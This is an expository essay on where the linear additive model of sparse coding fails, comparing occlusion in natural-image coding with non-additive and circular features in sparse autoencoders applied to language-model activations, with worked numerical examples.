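# Where the linear additive model fails in image coding and in neural network activations

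## The linear additive model in image coding and in network dictionaries

Sparse coding describes data as a sum of a few fixed patterns from a large set, which an algorithm learns from the data. Vision researchers developed it in the 1990s to account for cells in the visual cortex, and they applied it to photographs. In the 2020s, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks compute, began to apply nearly the same mathematics to the numbers inside language models. Each pattern is usually called an atom, and the full set a dictionary. Both fields assume that the parts of the data add together and that one number is enough to describe each part. The first assumption fails when a near object in a photograph hides what lies behind it instead of adding to it. The second can fail for a quantity such as the day of the week, which may lie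 on a circle that one fixed direction cannot trace.

### Patches and activations as vectors

A greyscale photograph is a grid of brightness values. The 256 values in a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, which is a point in a space of 256 dimensions. An atom for such patches is also a list of 256 numbers, so one can print it as a small picture. Researchers usually filter the photographs first so that zero stands for middle grey. Multiplying an atom by 2 then doubles its contrast, multiplying it by −1 swaps light and dark, and adding two atoms adds their values pixel by pixel.

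A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a small model with a layer of 512 neurons and collected 8 billion activation vectors from that layer, each containing 512 numbers. An atom here is a direction in a 512-dimensional space. Printing it as a picture would show nothing, so researchers find out what it stands for by looking up the texts on which its coefficient (the number that scales it) is large.

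### The model for images

Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), wanted to explain simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex of mammals that respond to a bar or edge at a particular place, angle and width. They assumed that a patch is a weighted sum of atoms. In the notation that Belsten, Frady and Olshausen use in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026), the model reads

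$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i s_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the patch, $a_i$ is the $i$-th atom (a vector with as many entries as $x$), $s_i$ is its coefficient, $m$ is the number of atoms, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, meaning whatever part of $x$ the atoms do not explain. The 1996 papers instead write $\phi_i$ for the atom and $a_i$ for the coefficient.

The atoms stay the same for all patches and the coefficients change from patch to patch. Both are unknown at the start. Apart from scaling constants, Olshausen and Field look for the values that minimise

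$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|x - \sum_i a_i s_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(s_i)$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error, summed over pixels. The function $S$ penalizes every nonzero coefficient, and the positive constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Olshausen and Field tried $|s|$, $\log(1+s^2)$ and $-e^{-s^2}$ for $S$ and got similar atoms each time. These penalties favour few active atoms. For example, with $S(s)=|s|$, coefficients of 1 and 0 have a total penalty of 1, while two coefficients of 0.71 have the same energy (sum of squares) but a total penalty of 1.42.

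The objective also has a probabilistic interpretation. If the noise is Gaussian, the squared error measures how unlikely the patch is given the coefficients, and the penalty on the coefficients measures how unlikely they are under the prior. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, derive the $|s|$ penalty from a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, so a coefficient is usually near zero and occasionally large.

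To learn the atoms, the algorithm first holds them fixed and adjusts the coefficients for each patch until $E$ stops falling. After a batch of patches, it moves every atom a little towards the leftover error, in proportion to that atom's coefficient. Olshausen and Field ran this with 192 atoms on 16×16 patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, for about 400,000 patch presentations. Nearly all the atoms became oriented stripes, each confined to one part of the patch and one range of widths, much like the response patterns of simple cells. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. Principal components analysis, an older method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch, most of which don't resemble the response patterns of any known cell. It uses only correlations between pairs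 of pixels, which don't capture lines and edges.

This result is a large part of why the linear model caught on, since the algorithm had no built-in information about edges. The sum is also convenient because its derivatives are simple and, as Lewicki and Olshausen note, with a Laplacian prior there is in most cases a single best setting of the coefficients for a patch. But in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) justify choosing a linear model on the grounds that simple cells respond "fairly" linearly. This fact about the brain doesn't establish whether scenes combine their parts by addition.

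The run with 192 atoms had fewer atoms than pixels. Later work used overcomplete dictionaries, which have more atoms than the data have dimensions. In *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) credit Olshausen and Field's 1997 follow-up paper with showing that an overcomplete dictionary described the cortical cells best. Lewicki and Olshausen compared a dictionary with one atom per pixel to a dictionary with two, and the larger one sampled position, angle and scale more densely.

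### Why researchers expected the same form in networks

The case for a linear model of activations came from how networks compute. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) hypothesise that two properties are widespread in neural networks. The first, decomposability, means that an activation vector breaks down into features, roughly the properties of the input that the network represents, and that the meaning of each feature does not depend on the values of the others. The second, linearity, means that each feature has its own direction and that the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its feature's strength. The interpretability literature now uses "linear representation hypothesis" to mean these two properties together with the condition that few features are present at once.

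Elhage and colleagues argue mostly that linear features are easy for a network to compute and use. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. A neuron whose weights encode a template gives a larger output the more closely the input matches it, so this computation naturally produces a feature with a direction and a strength. A neuron in the next layer can pick up that feature in a single step, which it could not do if the feature had a nonlinear form. Word embeddings (vectors that represent words) also provide evidence, since the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen", though Elhage and colleagues cite a dissenting paper.

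All this makes linear features efficient, but it doesn't show that all features are linear. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that a network can build nonlinear representations over several layers, though their intuition is that these are inefficient. They also note that whether a representation is linear depends on how the features are defined. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe how Li and colleagues reported features that were not directions, and Nanda then found another way to define the features under which they were. It is therefore hard to refute the linear hypothesis with one counterexample, because redefining the features may make them linear.

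A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature looks like weak activity in its neighbours, but this does little harm if features are rarely active together.

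Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When all features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so reading off one feature when only its neighbour is active gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, instead of 0. A negative bias followed by a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes this false signal. The experiment proves that superposition can arise in training, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

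If superposition occurs in language models, single neurons are the wrong units to study. Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The natural next step is to look for an overcomplete dictionary of directions, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) equates this task with the sparse dictionary learning of Olshausen and Field.

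### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector of coefficients $z$, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. In the form that Bricken and colleagues use,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b + W_{\text{dec}}\, z$$

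$W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are matrices of weights, and $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are constant vectors. Training adjusts all of them to minimise

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

which is again a squared error plus a price on active coefficients. Researchers call the entries $z_i$ latents.

The decoder is the image model in other letters. Multiplying a matrix by a vector scales each column of the matrix by the matching entry of the vector and adds up the results. So if $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, then, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes it out for an SAE without the constant $b$,

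$$W_{\text{dec}}\, z = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

The columns $d_i$ are the atoms $a_i$, and the latents $z_i$ are the coefficients $s_i$. Bricken and colleagues keep every atom at length one. Without a constraint on length, training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the coefficients, even though the code would be no sparser. Olshausen and Field prevent this by adjusting the atoms' lengths so that all coefficients keep equal variance.

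An SAE differs from the 1996 image model in two important ways. First, its ReLU makes every coefficient zero or positive, while coefficients in the image model can take either sign. One image atom can therefore represent both a light bar on a dark background and a dark bar on a light background, but an SAE would need two latents. Second, an SAE computes its coefficients in one pass instead of solving a new minimisation problem for each input, as sparse coding does.

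Bricken and colleagues tried several classic iterative methods before settling on the SAE. They chose it because it can handle billions of data points, and because they worried that an iterative solver might be too strong and extract features from the activations that the language model itself cannot read. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in general, and a network layer is certainly not doing it. An SAE has about the same computing power as such a layer, but its single pass may miss the best sparse code. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls the resulting loss the amortization gap.

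### Three assumptions in one formula

The formula $x = \sum_i a_i s_i + \varepsilon$ packs together three claims about the data.

- **Additivity.** The term $a_i s_i$ is the same whatever the other coefficients are. Adding a second part to the data leaves the contribution of the first untouched.
- **One-dimensionality.** Each part has one fixed direction $a_i$. It can grow, shrink or (in the image model) change sign, but it cannot turn.
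- **Sparsity.** For any one input, most of the $s_i$ are zero or close to it.

Each can hold without the others. Principal components analysis represents data as sums of fixed directions but doesn't favor sparse sums. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) distinguish the claim that every representation in a language model lies along a line from the claim that the model's states are sparse sums of representations. They dispute only the first.

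Without sparsity, the formula barely constrains the data, because any dictionary that spans the space can rebuild every vector exactly with freely chosen coefficients. The model has content because it requires that a *few* atoms be enough and that these atoms match the causes behind the data. Running the algorithm does not test additivity or one-dimensionality, because it can only return sums of scaled fixed atoms. Olshausen and Field checked their method on artificial images with known parts, and it recovered the parts, even overlapping ones. But they had made those images by adding the parts together, so the check shows only that the method finds the right atoms when the model is true.

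Additivity is easy to confuse with statistical independence, but two parts can add perfectly and still tend to occur together. The prior of Lewicki and Olshausen makes the separate assumption that the coefficients are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the rest.

### Linear reconstruction, nonlinear coefficients

In the linear additive model, the data are a linear function of the coefficients. Lewicki and Olshausen point out that the mapping from data back to coefficients is nonlinear, which is due to the sparsity cost. With a Gaussian prior and no noise, the coefficients would be a fixed matrix times the image.

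Suppose the dictionary has one atom of length one, the input is $x$ times that atom, and the penalty on the coefficient $s$ is $\lambda|s|$ with $\lambda = 0.5$. The best coefficient is $x - 0.5$ if $x$ is above 0.5, and zero if $x$ is between 0 and 0.5. Doubling the input from 0.4 to 0.8 therefore raises the coefficient from 0 to 0.3.

When a dictionary has several atoms, they also compete. Suppose the data have two dimensions, the dictionary holds $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and the diagonal $(0.71, 0.71)$, and $\lambda$ is very small. The input $(1,0)$ activates only the horizontal atom, and $(0,1)$ only the vertical one. Their sum $(1,1)$ activates only the diagonal atom, because its coefficient of 1.41 incurs a smaller penalty than coefficients of 1 on each of the other two. So the code for a sum of two inputs need not be the sum of their codes, even though every reconstruction is a weighted sum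 of atoms.

An SAE is nonlinear through its ReLU, but each latent depends only on its own weighted sum of the input, so no single latent can fully reproduce this competition. The diagonal latent is a minimal example of this amortization gap. To give the right coefficient on both $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, it needs a bias of zero and two input weights that sum to 1.41. At least one weight is then positive, so the latent also fires on $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, where it should be zero.

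Belsten and colleagues found competition of this kind in real data. They fitted nonnegative sparse coding to the three-dimensional colour values of single pixels from 503 natural images. When the dictionary had six atoms, they converged to red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. The minimisation made opposite hues exclude each other, while neighbouring hues combined to encode the shades between them.

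### What is known about the source of the data

Pixel values come from a process that physics describes well. Light leaves surfaces, travels in straight lines and reaches a sensor, and opaque objects block the light from whatever is behind them. We can describe this process without using a dictionary and compare the additive model with it.

Researchers can inspect every weight and arithmetic step in a network, but not the features that the dictionary's atoms should match. Elhage and colleagues had to invent synthetic features for their experiments because no ground truth exists for real ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats the atoms of an SAE as candidate estimates of feature directions, and notes that the researcher picks the size of the dictionary without knowing the number of features. Some ambiguities would remain with any amount of data. *From Approximation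 to Emergence* (2026) observes that no method relying on reconstruction alone can reliably tell apart two features that always occur together. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are in some deep sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They did find similar features in different models, and take this as a sign that features are more than an artefact of one network.

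## Two ways the model can be wrong

A photographer can put objects into a scene and take them out one at a time, and this is enough to test additivity. Let $f$ stand for the data (a patch or an activation vector) as a function of the causes present. For two causes A and B, the interaction term is

$$f(A,B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\text{neither})$$

If the parts add, A contributes a vector $p_A$, B contributes $p_B$, and the background contributes a constant vector $c$. The four terms are then $c + p_A + p_B$, $c + p_A$, $c + p_B$ and $c$, and everything cancels. The last term is needed because subtracting $f(A)$ and $f(B)$ removes the background twice.

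Suppose one paper disc partly covers another on a table. The table has brightness 0.2, the upper disc 0.9 and the lower disc 0.6. At a pixel where the discs overlap, the camera records 0.9 with both in place, so the interaction term is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4. This cancels the 0.4 that the lower disc adds to the table's brightness when it is there alone. At every other pixel the term is zero.

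With more than two causes, the interaction between a pair can depend on which others are present. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) computes the interaction term for two SAE latents against a background of other latents, then averages over backgrounds. Terms with opposite signs can cancel, so the average can be zero even when the individual terms are not. Three or more causes can also interact jointly. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) gives the example $x_1x_2 + \sin(x_2 + x_3 + x_4)$, in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact as a pair and $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ interact jointly. A joint interaction can exist only if every smaller interaction among its variables also exists, so checking every pair against every background is enough to detect whether there is any interaction.

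One-dimensionality is a property of a single cause. We can check it by varying that cause with all the others absent and subtracting $f(\text{neither})$ from each result. If the cause is one-dimensional, the resulting vectors are all positive multiples of a fixed atom, so they lie on one ray from zero. In the image model, where coefficients can be negative, they may lie anywhere on the full line. A bright bar one pixel wide, moving across a strip of three pixels, gives $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. No two of these are multiples of each other, so the bar's position has no single direction.

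This definition depends on a judgement about what counts as one cause. A location on a map needs two numbers, but it is natural to treat latitude and longitude as two causes with one number each. Engels and colleagues propose a statistical test for whether a feature splits this way.

### Each failure without the other

The discs fail only at additivity. Paint either disc lighter or darker, photograph it alone, and subtract the empty table. The result is always a multiple of the same picture, a filled circle. The same combination is easy to write down for activations:

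$$x = s_A a + s_B b + s_A s_B\, c$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fixed vectors. Each cause alone moves $x$ along a ray, but together they also add a term in a direction that neither produces alone.

The opposite case is a sum whose terms can bend. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call it an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

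$S$ is the small set of concepts present, $m_i$ is a point on concept $i$'s curve or surface, and $f_i$ places that point in activation space. If every curve is a ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues adopt the formula as a case they can analyse rigorously, and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) tested a sum of this kind on networks that turn an image into a single vector. They gave every value of every concept its own vector, so red, green and blue have three vectors that need not lie on a line. Across several families of networks, adding one vector per concept explained between 40% and 60% of the variance, against 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Curved concepts can't account for the rest, because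 each value's vector can already point anywhere. At least part of the shortfall therefore looks like a failure of additivity. However, they rescaled the vectors before measuring to keep a few large directions from dominating, which also gives more weight to small directions that may matter little.

The table gives an example of each failure in each field.

| | Parts do not add | A part is not one direction |
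|---|---|---|
| **Images** | A disc covers part of another disc | A bar moves sideways across the patch |
| **Networks** | "Star" and "coffee" together mean Starbucks | The days of the week lie on a circle |

The evidence behind the Starbucks example is the weakest of the four. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) argues that an SAE with atoms for "star" and "coffee" can't distinguish the company from a text that mentions both, unless it has a separate atom for the company. The paper adds terms to the decoder that are scaled by products of latents, like the vector $c$ above. In GPT-2 small (an early language model from OpenAI), the product of a "star" latent and a "coffee" latent picked out contexts about Starbucks. This is suggestive, but finding a useful product term in a decoder doesn't measure the interaction term in the activations.

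### What "linear" means

Discussions of these failures are easy to misread because "linear" has had two meanings. *Toy Models of Superposition* defined a linear representation as one in which features correspond to directions. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah wrote that this definition had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He proposed to keep the word for the mathematical claim, which has two parts:

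- **Composition as addition.** The vector for several features together is the sum of their separate vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling.** A stronger instance of a feature has a longer vector in the same direction.

Composition as addition is the same as additivity. Intensity as scaling is weaker than one-dimensionality, because it requires a ray for each value of a feature but lets different values, such as Tuesday and Wednesday, have different rays. A multi-dimensional feature can therefore be linear in this sense.

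Olah considers addition and scaling by far the deeper property. A researcher who looks for one fixed value of a multi-dimensional feature, such as Tuesday, will still find a direction for it, so most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change. If representations were not mathematically linear, the field would be "back to the drawing board" on questions as basic as how to think about a network's weights. He also says he is not at all confident the definitions will last.

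Engels and colleagues agree with the distinction. They explain in a footnote that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace. The circles are non-linear only in the narrower sense used in the paper's title, that this subspace has more than one dimension. Their revised superposition hypothesis therefore keeps the sum but replaces each term $\mathbf{v}_i f_i(t)$, a direction times a number, with $\mathbf{V}_i \mathbf{f}_i(t)$, a matrix times a short vector.

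### Products, circles and cones

The brightness of a matt surface is the illumination multiplied by the reflectance, which is the fraction of light the surface sends back. Suppose the illumination is 1 or 3 and the reflectance is 0.2 or 0.8. With the lower values as the baseline, the interaction term is 2.4 − 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.2, so the effects of illumination and reflectance do not add. If the camera recorded log brightness, the term would be zero, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Whether the effects add therefore depends on the scale of measurement as well as on the causes.

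No strictly increasing change of the brightness scale makes the discs additive. If we replace every brightness $v$ by $g(v)$, where $g$ is any strictly increasing function, the interaction term at the overlap becomes $g(0.9) - g(0.9) - g(0.6) + g(0.2)$, or $g(0.2) - g(0.6)$, which is never zero. With activations, researchers have less freedom to choose a scale, since the network computes with the activations themselves and not with their logarithms.

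A circle raises a different doubt. The point at angle $\theta$ is

$$(\cos\theta, \sin\theta) = \cos\theta\,(1,0) + \sin\theta\,(0,1)$$

This is still a sum of two fixed directions, each scaled by a number, but the atoms no longer match the causes. The weekday is one cause, and its cosine and sine cannot vary separately because their squares always add up to 1, so either one determines the other up to its sign. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that any multi-dimensional feature can be rewritten as a sum of one-dimensional ones. Under their stricter hypothesis, the pieces of an irreducible feature do not count as separate features.

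If the feature also varies in intensity, the circle becomes a cone, with the angle giving the day and the distance from the tip giving the strength. Each day has its own ray, so the cone satisfies intensity as scaling, but it fails one-dimensionality because the days don't share a single ray. A spiral fails both conditions. If a quantity moves outward as it turns, two of its values can lie at the same angle but different distances. Lengthening the vector for one value then produces the vector for the other, which violates intensity as scaling. The spiral still fits in a plane, so it counts as "linear" in the sense used in the footnote by Engels and colleagues.

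### Four signs of failure

In both failures, the dictionary can still rebuild the input, because an overcomplete dictionary normally spans the whole space. (If coefficients cannot be negative, as in an SAE, including an atom and its opposite for each dimension is enough.) For example, the photograph of the two discs has an exact linear code, which adds 0.7 times the upper disc and 0.4 times the lower one to the empty table, then subtracts 0.4 times a lens-shaped atom that covers the overlap. The wrong model causes problems other than failed reconstruction.

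One consequence is extra atoms. The lens corresponds to no object on the table, and if either disc moves, the overlap changes shape and the dictionary needs another lens. A curved feature can also lead to extra atoms, but for a different reason. Two perpendicular atoms with signed coefficients can rebuild a circle, but one atom pointing straight at a spot between them incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than a mix of the two. Engels and colleagues argue that the penalty therefore favours many atoms where two would span the feature. Bhalla and colleagues found such an excess in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. They examined only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, and these still used far more atoms for a typical curved concept than it has dimensions. Extra atoms alone are weak evidence that the additive model is wrong, though, since a dictionary may contain an atom for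 Starbucks simply because the network represents the company as a separate feature.

The coefficients also become dependent. The lens atom is active only when both discs are, and its coefficient is always the negative of the lower disc's. When atoms each cover a stretch of a circle, activity in one instead makes activity in distant ones unlikely. Bhalla and colleagues look for both patterns with an Ising model, which assigns each pair of latents a positive or negative coupling after allowing for how often each is active and for the influence of the other latents. Dependence can also have other causes, such as objects that tend to appear together or a change in contrast that scales all of a patch's coefficients.

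Another sign is a reconstruction error that stops shrinking as the dictionary grows. If the algorithm may use only a few atoms per input, it will leave out some of the lenses, and new arrangements of objects keep requiring new lenses. But rare features also leave an error. In the same set of updates, Olah describes an SAE with 13 million latents that had atoms for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while the language model had information about individual coffee shops there. He estimates that at least a hundred times as many features remain. A low error doesn't show that the linear model is right, either. Koromilas and colleagues compared their decoder, which includes product terms, with an ordinary one in twelve settings, and the product terms lowered the squared error in only three. This fits their view that an ordinary SAE covers compound meanings with dedicated atoms, but we would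 also expect it if there were little interaction to capture.

The remaining sign is an intervention that has the wrong effect. Deleting the lower disc's term from the photograph's code lowers the brightness of the overlap to 0.5, but a real photograph of the upper disc alone has a brightness of 0.9 there. The deletion therefore leaves a dark, lens-shaped patch on a disc it should not have changed. Bhalla and colleagues expect a similar problem with curved features, where strengthening one latent pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

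In a network, however, researchers usually judge an intervention by its effect on the output, and the layers between the two can create interactions of their own. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, on a task about choosing a later year. Disabling one block of neurons lowered the score for correct answers by 0.374, and disabling another lowered it by 0.517. Disabling both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, and this excess is the interaction term. Ma and colleagues isolate this effect by removing subsets of an SAE's terms $z_i d_i$ from an activation vector, so that the changes to the activation add by construction. They measure how much of the variation in the model's behaviour is not predicted by summing the individual effects. The median shortfall was above zero in all 57 settings but often small, such as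 about 2% for subject–verb agreement in the language model Mistral-7B. A non-additive effect on the output is therefore not enough to show that the activations themselves fail to add.

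## Why occlusion breaks addition in images

An opaque surface blocks the light from whatever lies behind it, so each pixel of a photograph records one surface, the nearest along its line of sight. Lee, Mumford and Huang (2001), in *Occlusion Models for Natural Images*, contrast this rule with a sum over transparent objects. If $v_i$ is the brightness of surface $i$ and $t_i$ is its distance from the camera, the two rules for a pixel $p$ are

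$$J(p) = \sum_{i \text{ covers } p} v_i \qquad\qquad I(p) = v_k, \quad k = \arg\min_{i \text{ covers } p} t_i$$

Every surface at the pixel contributes to the sum $J$, but $I$ depends only on the brightness of the nearest one. Addition is the right rule for sound, because waveforms add. But applying it to image patches means ignoring occlusion, as Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke point out in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* (2013).

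### Two surfaces on six pixels

In a strip of six pixels with a black background of value 0, surface A has value 4 and covers pixels 1 to 4. Surface B has value 1, covers pixels 3 to 6 and lies in front. The camera records $(4,4,1,1,1,1)$, while the sum would be $(4,4,5,5,1,1)$, so the interaction term is −4 on pixels 3 and 4 and zero elsewhere. If A were in front, the image would be $(4,4,4,4,1,1)$ and the interaction on the overlap would be −1. In both cases, the interaction there is the negative of the hidden surface's value. Addition ignores depth order, so the sum is the same whichever surface is in front.

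Now suppose a dictionary contains the two surfaces as atoms, $a = (1,1,1,1,0,0)$ and $b = (0,0,1,1,1,1)$. The true brightnesses, 4 and 1, give a squared error of 32, all of it on the overlap. Least squares does better by solving

$$4s_A + 2s_B = 10, \qquad 2s_A + 4s_B = 4$$

where the numbers on the left are inner products between atoms and those on the right are inner products of each atom with the image. The solution is $s_A \approx 2.67$ and $s_B \approx -0.33$. The reconstruction is off by 1.33 at every pixel, and its squared error of 10.67 is 30% of the image's sum of squares. The coefficients also misdescribe the scene, since A comes out too dark and B, which is in plain view, has a negative brightness. If coefficients cannot be negative, the best values are 2.5 and 0, and B disappears from the code.

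Adding a third atom on the overlap, $c = (0,0,1,1,0,0)$, allows an exact fit with coefficients 4, 1 and −4. The third coefficient is always the negative of the hidden surface's coefficient, as it was for the lens-shaped atom with the two discs. This dependence contradicts the usual prior that coefficients are independent.

Another exact code, with a smaller penalty, adds 4 times the fragment $(1,1,0,0,0,0)$ to 1 times $b$. With atoms of length one and the penalty $|s|$, its penalty is 7.66, compared with 15.66 for the code with three atoms, so sparse coding would select it if the dictionary contained the fragment. Its two coefficients can vary freely. However, the fragment depicts the visible part of A, and if B moves by one pixel the dictionary needs a different fragment, so the dependence is now in the choice of atoms rather than the sizes of the coefficients.

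### The dead leaves model

A photograph doesn't show the hidden parts of surfaces, so researchers can't compute the interaction term directly. They can instead compare the statistics of photographs with those of artificial scenes whose rule of combination they control. The standard artificial scene is the dead leaves model, which Georges Matheron introduced in 1968 and which researchers first used to analyse materials. The name refers to leaves falling on the ground, seen from above. In 1997, Ruderman used the model to explain correlations between the pixels of natural images, and Lee and colleagues then developed a version with the same statistics at every scale.

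To draw a sample, one repeatedly places a disc with a random radius, position and grey level on the image. If one works from back to front, each disc overwrites what is under it, and the process has to run until the statistics settle. It is simpler to work from front to back, with each new disc filling only the pixels that are still empty, and to stop when none are left. Both orders give the same distribution of images. Lee and colleagues drew their scenes at 16 times the final resolution and averaged each 16×16 block into one pixel, because a camera's sensors also average the light that reaches them.

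The distribution of radii determines whether the images are scale-invariant, meaning that magnifying them leaves their statistics unchanged. Suppose we magnify an image by a factor of 2. The discs spread over four times the area, and those with radii between 1 and 2 now have radii between 2 and 4, an interval twice as wide. The number of discs per unit of area and unit of radius therefore falls by a factor of 8. For the magnified image to match the original, discs of radius $2r$ must already have been 8 times rarer than discs of radius $r$, which gives

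$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{r^3}$$

Since a disc's area grows as $r^2$, each doubling of the radius contributes the same total area, so the model needs a smallest and a largest radius. Without a smallest radius, microscopic discs would cover everything, and without a largest, a single disc would almost certainly fill the frame. Lee and colleagues used radii from 1/8 of a pixel to 2,048 pixels in images 256 pixels wide. These limits make the model only approximately scale-invariant. *Modeling occlusion and scaling in natural images* later derived a model that has neither limit but still contains uniform regions.

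### Tests against photographs

Lee and colleagues compared 1,000 simulated images with about 4,000 photographs from Holland and 214 from around Bristol, using the logarithm of brightness throughout. In the photographs, the histogram of differences between neighbouring pixels has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. The dead leaves model reproduces both, because two neighbours usually fall on the same surface and occasionally straddle an edge. The curve $e^{-|x/s|^{\alpha}}$ fits each histogram closely, with $\alpha = 0.68$ for the photographs and 0.78 for the simulations (a Gaussian would have $\alpha = 2$).

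Another test used the joint distribution of the values at two pixels a distance $q$ apart. In the model, before any averaging, the two pixels lie on the same surface with probability $P_{\text{same}}(q)$ and have equal values. Otherwise their values are independent. The nearest disc that covers at least one of them decides which case applies, so

$$P_{\text{same}}(q) = \frac{p_2(q)}{p_1(q) + p_2(q)}$$

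where $p_2$ is the probability that a disc covers both pixels and $p_1$ the probability that it covers exactly one. A smoothed version of this mixture fitted the photographs well at distances from 1 to 128 pixels. But in photographs, pixels on the "same" surface differed more the further apart they were, while in simulations they did not. Lee and colleagues infer that real objects have parts, as a forest has trees and a tree has leaves.

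The model also did not reproduce the long-distance covariance of photographs, perhaps because of the sky. Some of its successes were easy to get. The grey levels of the discs came from the photographs, so the single-pixel statistics were bound to match. When Lee and colleagues imitated particular kinds of scene, they could choose the shapes and sizes, using ellipses for vegetation and squares for buildings. *VibrantLeaves* (2025) describes a more practical success, in which engineers train networks on dead leaves images to restore photographs. It lists the size distribution among the reasons this works.

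In *Stochastic Models for Generic Images*, Mumford and Gidas (2001) modelled a scale-invariant image as a sum of independent objects and found a basic failure in the model. With no surface to hide them, clouds of tiny objects lie everywhere, and their many small contributions smooth out the histogram of any filter's output (a filter here is a weighted sum of nearby pixels). But the measured histograms all look singular at zero, with a sharp peak there. Occlusion produces this peak because a large surface hides the tiny objects behind it and leaves a blank region.

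This is good evidence against that family of models, particularly since one of its inventors co-wrote the paper favouring occlusion, but it doesn't rule out every additive model. Mumford and Gidas acknowledge that finite data cannot contradict a smooth histogram outright. Their argument also depends on scale invariance, since a sum of only a few objects would leave blank regions too. The heavy tails are weaker evidence, because a linear model with a Laplacian prior on its coefficients can also produce them.

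### Occluding and transparent scenes

The best-known regularity of photographs is that their power spectrum falls roughly as $1/k^2$, where $k$ is the spatial frequency. The power spectrum measures how much of the variance belongs to coarse and fine patterns. It is a second-order statistic, so it depends only on correlations between pairs of pixels. Balboa, Tyler and Grzywacz, in *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images* (2001), attributed the power law to occlusion and argued that it appears under many distributions of object size, whereas Ruderman had attributed it to the size distribution itself.

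*Scaling and Power Spectra of Natural Images* (Millane, Alzaidi and Hsiao, 2003) compares simulated images of discs that hide one another with images in which the values of overlapping discs are summed. The power spectra had practically identical slopes at high frequencies, although the summed images followed a straight line on the logarithmic plot over a smaller range. Giving the summed discs soft edges made the spectrum fall much faster, with an exponent above 4 instead of about 2.8. The slope in these images therefore depended strongly on sharp edges and hardly at all on occlusion.

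Zylberberg, Pfau and DeWeese (2012), in *Dead leaves and the dirty ground*, explain much of this mathematically. They gave each disc a brightness $b$ and a transparency $\tau$, so that laying it on a pixel of value $I$ changes the pixel to

$$(1-\tau)\,b + \tau I$$

An opaque disc has $\tau = 0$. If B in the six-pixel example instead has $\tau = 0.5$, it only partially occludes A. It contributes 0.5 of its own and passes half of A's 4, so the overlap has value 2.5. Addition would give 4.5, so the interaction is −2. For any $\tau$, the interaction is $-4(1-\tau)$.

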